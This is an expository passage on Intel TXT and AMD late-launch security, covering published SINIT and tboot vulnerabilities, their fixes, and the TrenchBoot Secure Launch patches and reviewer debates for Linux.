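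Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011) reported a more serious error two years later, in *Attacking Intel TXT® via SINIT code execution hijacking*. SINIT reads a table in which the firmware describes the machine's VT-d hardware. The table is unsigned, so an attacker who controls the machine before the launch can change it. SINIT trusted the length stated in the table, and a false length let the researchers run their own code with SINIT's privileges.

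This attack was especially damaging because the attacker's code ran after the processor had recorded the hash of a genuine SINIT module in PCR 17, but before SINIT had measured the program to be launched. The code could therefore record the hash of an approved hypervisor and start a different one. It could also skip Launch Control Policy, the owner's rules about what may launch, because SINIT enforced them only after reading the table. The attacker could thus falsify the measurement itself, whereas the earlier attacks corrupted a good program after the launch had measured it.

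SINIT also has access to SMM memory, so the attacker could install a backdoor there. This is why a corrected SINIT module was not enough:

- The old module still carried Intel's valid signature, so an attacker could supply it instead of the new one. Owners therefore had to reseal their secrets to the new module's PCR 17 value, so that a launch with the old module could not unseal them.
- Resealing alone left another route open. An attacker could run the old module, plant a backdoor in SMM, and then perform a genuine launch with the new module. Every measurement would be correct, and the backdoor could still alter the hypervisor afterwards. The processor had to refuse the old module altogether, which required new microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out complex instructions.
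- A processor loses its microcode updates when it restarts. The firmware therefore had to load the new microcode at every boot, before an attacker could run anything.
- An attacker might try to restore the old microcode or firmware. The new microcode blocked downgrades, and Intel expected manufacturers to block firmware downgrades as well.

Intel learned of the flaw on 28 July 2011 and published its advisory on 5 December. It also moved the policy check to the start of SINIT, so if Intel finds another bug in a module, an owner's policy can block that module before it reaches the faulty code, without a microcode or firmware update.

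Wojtczuk and Rutkowska thought a working STM would have been the proper fix, since it could have contained the SMM backdoor. The actual fix used a microcode update instead, and they noted that this put the firmware back in TXT's TCB, because an attacker who controls the firmware can leave out the update and run the old module.

They also questioned why the processor checks Intel's signature on SINIT, since a verifier could reject a bad module from its measurement alone. Intel answered that SINIT needs access to SMM memory to measure an STM, and that many manufacturers want to keep their SMM code confidential. The signature therefore protects that code as well as the launch.

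Later research also undermined the assumption in Bursuc and colleagues' proof that the processor works correctly. Pwnie Awards' *The 2020 Pwnie Winner For Most Under-Hyped Research* (2020) describes two VT-d vulnerabilities, found by Gabriel Negreira Barbosa, Rodrigo Rubira Branco and Joe Cihula, that let an attacker run code both in SMM and inside a signed TXT module. The flaws were in the processor, so they did not depend on any manufacturer's SMM code, and the proof cannot cover such flaws.

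### A coding error in tboot

A launch can also go wrong because of a flaw in the program it starts. Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, found such a flaw in tboot that appeared when a computer went to sleep and woke. Sleep cuts the TPM's power and the dynamic PCRs lose their values, so on waking tboot performs a new launch and measures the kernel again.

SINIT measured tboot's code and constants but not its writable data, some of which determined which functions tboot used to record measurements. An attacker with kernel privileges could change that data before the machine went to sleep. After the machine woke, the PCRs would hold the measurements of a normal kernel although a modified one was running. The model in the 2017 proof does not allow for this attack because it assumes that a program's hash identifies all of its behavior.

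Han and colleagues could test only a few machines, because others did not support TXT or did not work with tboot. The attack succeeded with both TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0, as expected of a software bug, and did not require control of the firmware or a flaw in SMM. The researchers wrote a patch that removed the exposed data from writable memory, and the tboot project adopted it.

The same paper reports a design gap in the static root of trust that also involves sleep. The TPM 2.0 specification was unclear about what should happen if a computer wakes and the TPM has no saved state to restore. An attacker could use this to reset the static PCRs on all six TPM 2.0 configurations that Han and colleagues tested, but on none of the five TPM 1.2 configurations. A Dell desktop was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 but not with a TPM 1.2, despite running the same firmware version.

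One patch fixed the flaw in tboot for everyone who installed it, but closing the gap in the specification required each manufacturer to update its own firmware. Han and colleagues also wanted the specification changed. Fixing SMM required even more changes. Intel could correct a faulty SINIT module within months, but a remedy for SMM needed new processor features, firmware from every manufacturer, and an operating system that checks the result.

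### How far this applies to AMD

None of these attacks targeted SKINIT. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska wrote in early 2009 that they had not looked at AMD's technology thoroughly and declined to comment on it. Han and colleagues ran their late-launch tests on Intel machines. The lack of a published break of SKINIT may therefore only reflect where researchers have looked.

*Breaking Hardware Enforced Security With Hypervisors* (Sharkey, 2016) calls AMD's design very similar to TXT. But according to Han and colleagues' summary, the attack imitates Intel's launch. A malicious hypervisor hides beneath the operating system, emulates SENTER and the TPM, and supplies forged PCR values. This can deceive software on the same machine, but it should fail against a remote verifier who checks the TPM's certificate, because an emulated TPM has no certified signing key.

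AMD's original launch uses no vendor module, so it has no direct equivalent of the 2009 and 2011 SINIT bugs, but the author of a secure loader can make similar mistakes. The SMM problem is not specific to Intel. Microsoft says that, for the business computers it calls Secured-core PCs, both Intel and AMD have developed ways to isolate SMM and report what it can access.

The formal proof also matches AMD's design less closely. Bursuc and colleagues present their model as covering both vendors, but the processor in their model measures an STM along with the loader, while the original SKINIT instruction measures only the loader.

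## Software and firmware that use late launch

Intel's tboot is a loader that can launch Xen or Linux and supports only Intel TXT. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska used it to launch Xen in their 2009 attack. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel(R) TXT Overview* describes how tboot works, though it still lists chipsets from around 2008.

### tboot

An ordinary bootloader starts tboot as if it were the kernel. It also loads the real kernel, its initial file system (the initrd) and Intel's SINIT module. tboot executes SENTER if it finds that the machine supports TXT and has a suitable SINIT module. Otherwise it starts the kernel without a late launch. Someone who installs the wrong SINIT file may therefore see a normal boot, and only the PCRs will show that no launch took place.

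In a successful launch, SINIT measures tboot and passes control back to it. tboot then prepares the machine for the kernel:

1. It checks the environment, including whether the TPM's non-volatile memory is locked and whether the memory map contains invalid entries.
2. It wakes the other processors. They ignore the usual wake-up signals after a TXT launch, so tboot puts each one in a tiny virtual machine that waits for the kernel's signal and then gets out of the way. The kernel needs no special wake-up code.
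3. It applies the owner's launch policy, if there is one, to the kernel and initrd.
4. It blocks devices from all of RAM and starts the kernel. The kernel has to boot with its VT-d driver switched on, so that it can replace this blanket block with page-by-page rules.

tboot's policy is separate from Intel's Launch Control Policy. SINIT enforces Intel's policy, which decides whether tboot may start, while tboot's own policy decides which kernel may follow. Its rules depend on data in the TPM's non-volatile memory, and the owner can make tboot halt when a check fails or just log the failure and continue. With no policy, tboot launches any kernel.

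A remote check works even without a policy. The verifier has to recognise the hashes of both tboot and the kernel, because SINIT measures only tboot, and tboot measures the kernel.

Linux also needs tboot when it shuts down or sleeps, because TXT has to end first. This defends against attackers who crash a machine, take control when it reboots and read whatever is left in memory. The kernel jumps back into tboot, which cleans up, turns TXT off and puts the machine into the state the kernel requested.

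Before the machine sleeps with its memory powered, tboot computes a keyed checksum over the kernel's memory and seals it with the TPM. When the machine wakes, tboot performs a new launch and checks the memory against the sealed value. The policy again determines what happens if they differ. Han and colleagues' 2018 attack exploited this sleep and wake sequence.

### Why TrenchBoot put the launch in the kernel

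TrenchBoot is an open-source project that aims to provide one launch method for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its Linux feature, Secure Launch, does not use tboot. When the project posted version 14 of its kernel patches, Hansen (2025), in *[PATCH v14 00/19] x86*, asked why Linux needed TrenchBoot when it already supported TXT. Hansen works at Intel and helps maintain Linux's x86 code.

According to Smith (2025), in *Re*, somebody submitted AMD support to the tboot project, which rejected it because tboot covers only Intel TXT. Smith, who leads TrenchBoot, could then either write another standalone loader or put the launch in Linux. A new loader would have needed its own connections to the kernel, and Smith expected reviewers to ask why the code wasn't already in the kernel.

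Smith's main reason was flexibility. Some machines use Linux as a bootloader, and a running Linux kernel can also start another kernel directly. In both cases, a late launch from Linux could give the next kernel a fresh chain of measurements. Smith did not want Linux to drop tboot, since some users may prefer a small separate program to handle TXT.

TrenchBoot defines "late launch" more narrowly than usual. Philipson (2025), in *[PATCH v13 00/19] x86*, uses the term for a dynamic launch by an operating system that is already running, and calls a dynamic launch from the normal boot chain into the final operating system an "early launch". The current patches mainly support early launch.

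### How Secure Launch works

Philipson and Smith (2026), in *[PATCH v16 00/38] x86*, posted the 16th version of their patch series on 15 May 2026. It has 38 patches, applies to Linux 7.0 and supports only Intel TXT. AMD support is on hold until reviewers settle the common code. The series was still a proposal then, and it is unclear whether the maintainers have since merged it.

Philipson and Smith (2026), in *[PATCH v16 15/38] Documentation/security*, describe the launch sequence in the accompanying documentation, which they rewrote for this version. The bootloader puts the kernel, initrd and SINIT in memory, and fills in a table that specifies what the kernel should measure and which PCR should hold each result. On a UEFI machine, the kernel's startup code runs first, shuts down the firmware's boot services, and then calls a small stub that executes SENTER. SINIT passes control to a new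 entry point in the kernel, which wakes the other processors and measures the initrd, the command line and the boot parameters before the kernel uses them.

An attacker may have controlled the bootloader, so the kernel cannot trust the bootloader's data. For example, TXT protects memory above and below 4 GB separately, and the kernel rejects any buffer that crosses that boundary. Philipson and Smith note that such a buffer most likely comes from a misconfigured bootloader but could also indicate an attack.

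The kernel can record its own measurements, such as the hash of the initrd, in PCR 20, and information about the user's signing authority in PCR 19. This keeps them separate from the platform's measurements in PCRs 17 and 18, and an owner can choose which combination to seal a secret to. Windows uses PCR 20 for its SMM isolation level, so a verifier has to know which operating system is running before it can interpret that register.

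Secure Launch removes tboot from the TCB, but the kernel has to do the same work. The entry code and the first checks come to about 1,500 lines, and a small TPM driver adds 567. The rest of Linux, which is also in the TCB, is far larger. Philipson and Smith advise users to build the kernel with as few drivers and features as possible. In their most extreme example, the kernel can use only a local disk and perhaps a network connection for attestation.

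They also warn against running VT-d in passthrough mode, which would leave the kernel completely exposed to devices once TXT's temporary protection ends. A verifier that approves the kernel's hash but overlooks a command-line setting like this could wrongly conclude that the kernel is safe.

### What the reviewers contested

In October 2024, the x86 maintainer Thomas Gleixner (tglx, 2024) called version 11 of the series "pretty reasonable" and was inclined to merge it once the cryptography and TPM reviewers agreed, but five more versions followed.

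Biesheuvel (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86*, tested version 15 of the patch series on an old HP laptop and got it to work, but objected that the design made the bootloader depend on too many details of TXT and of the layout of a compressed Linux kernel. Biesheuvel expected this to become a maintenance burden. The design also would not carry over to 64-bit Arm, where the kernel has no built-in decompressor.

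Biesheuvel proposed that the bootloader do minimal preparation and offer the kernel two functions. The kernel would start and decompress itself as usual, call one function to report its location in memory, and call the other to trigger the launch. Smith (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86*, liked this for UEFI machines but also wanted to support other firmware, such as coreboot. After so many versions of the patches, Smith asked for the x86 maintainers' approval before starting another rewrite.

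Version 16 adopts much of the proposal. One patch moves the entry point into the core kernel (Philipson, Biesheuvel and Smith, 2026, *[PATCH v16 30/38] x86/slaunch*), and another lets the kernel call back into the bootloader.

They had a smaller dispute about SHA-1, an old hash function. A TPM 2.0 can keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash function. If the launch leaves a bank unused, malware could later fill it with false measurements, so the kernel "caps" the bank by extending it with a fixed value. Biesheuvel asked why capping the SHA-1 bank required code to compute SHA-1, when a single fixed byte was enough for other banks. Version 16 still includes the SHA-1 code.

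### UEFI runtime services

Biesheuvel's test also revealed the problem with UEFI runtime services, the firmware functions that still run with kernel privileges after the launch. Linux uses them to change firmware settings, such as which bootloader to start. Biesheuvel asked whether an exploit hidden in that code would defeat DRTM entirely.

Smith had argued early in the project for an option to measure the services, but considered SMM the larger concern. Measuring the services would also make verification harder, because a verifier would again have to recognise the hashes of many firmware versions.

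Biesheuvel's alternative was to disable the services by default, as Linux's real-time configuration already does. But some software needs them, such as an installer, which has to change a firmware setting so that the computer will start the new system.

Andy Lutomirski, quoted in a later reply by Smith, first suggested saving such changes in a file and applying them at the next boot, before the launch. H. Peter Anvin replied that a machine booting from a network or a CD may have no permanent place to store the file. Biesheuvel thought the bootloader could handle the updates, because the kernel could communicate with it through the bootloader's configuration file. Anvin (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86* objected that the kernel does not always have such a channel.

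Lutomirski also had a simpler idea, in which the services would start disabled and an administrator could turn them back on with a switch that first extends a PCR. Because the extension comes first and software cannot undo it, the firmware code cannot erase the record that it had a chance to run. From then on the machine could not attest to its earlier state, and the user might have to reboot to unlock sealed data, which Lutomirski thought was the correct behaviour.

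This looks like the best of the proposals, since it needs little code and leaves the decision with the verifier. Biesheuvel thought Linux should record the state of the runtime services whether or not it had performed a late launch, but would also have liked to confine them in a virtual machine. Smith supported the switch and asked for an option to record the change in one of the DRTM registers. The list of changes in version 16, posted three months later, does not mention runtime services.

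### AMD's DRTM service

With SKINIT alone, the loader must protect the kernel from devices. Much like Intel's SINIT, the service on AMD's Secure Processor measures a kernel only if the kernel is already in a protected region. The kernel must also fit in 64 MB.

Unlike bare SKINIT, the service can also reject a loader that fails the signature or hash check. It then extends PCRs 18, 19 and 20 with a fixed value and stops the launch sequence. Secrets sealed to the normal values of those registers stay locked.

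On AMD's servers, a verifier still has to trust the DRTM service, which is vendor code, although AMD describes DRTM as removing the firmware and bootloader from the TCB. More seriously, AMD's server implementation does not support the SMM Supervisor, a program that keeps SMM code away from the operating system's memory. Without it, a server's SMM code can still tamper with a correctly measured kernel. On systems that do support the supervisor, software installs it at boot and the DRTM service authenticates it.

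Draft SKINIT patches for Linux and the GRUB bootloader appeared on TrenchBoot's mailing list in December 2024, and second drafts followed in April 2025. Xen developers were still discussing a separate patch series for their hypervisor in January 2026.

Arm's specification allows either firmware or dedicated hardware to carry out the launch. If firmware does it, the verifier still has to trust that firmware.

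### Windows and the extent of use

Windows also uses late launch, as part of a set of protections that Microsoft calls System Guard. The SMM check that Tanda analysed depends on it.

There appear to be no public figures for how many Windows or Linux computers perform a late launch, and hardware support is a poor guide to use. In *Re*, Persaud (2025), who managed a joint Intel and Citrix project that used tboot in 2012, says that Intel limits TXT on client machines to its vPro line, although it has gradually widened that line. Most AMD processors have SKINIT, but Persaud says that DRTM on AMD also needs a separate TPM chip. Many AMD computers have only a TPM built into the processor's firmware, so they have the launch instruction but cannot use it for DRTM. Persaud labels these remarks as opinion.

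Qubes OS, an open-source operating system focused on security, is adding TrenchBoot to its Anti Evil Maid feature, which helps users detect tampering with the boot process. OpenXT, an open-source virtualisation platform, uses tboot today and proposes to replace it with TrenchBoot, partly to support AMD and partly because tboot has trouble with the TPM's event log and with UEFI. Persaud wrote that OpenXT would move its development to TrenchBoot only after Linux and Xen had accepted support for both Intel and AMD.
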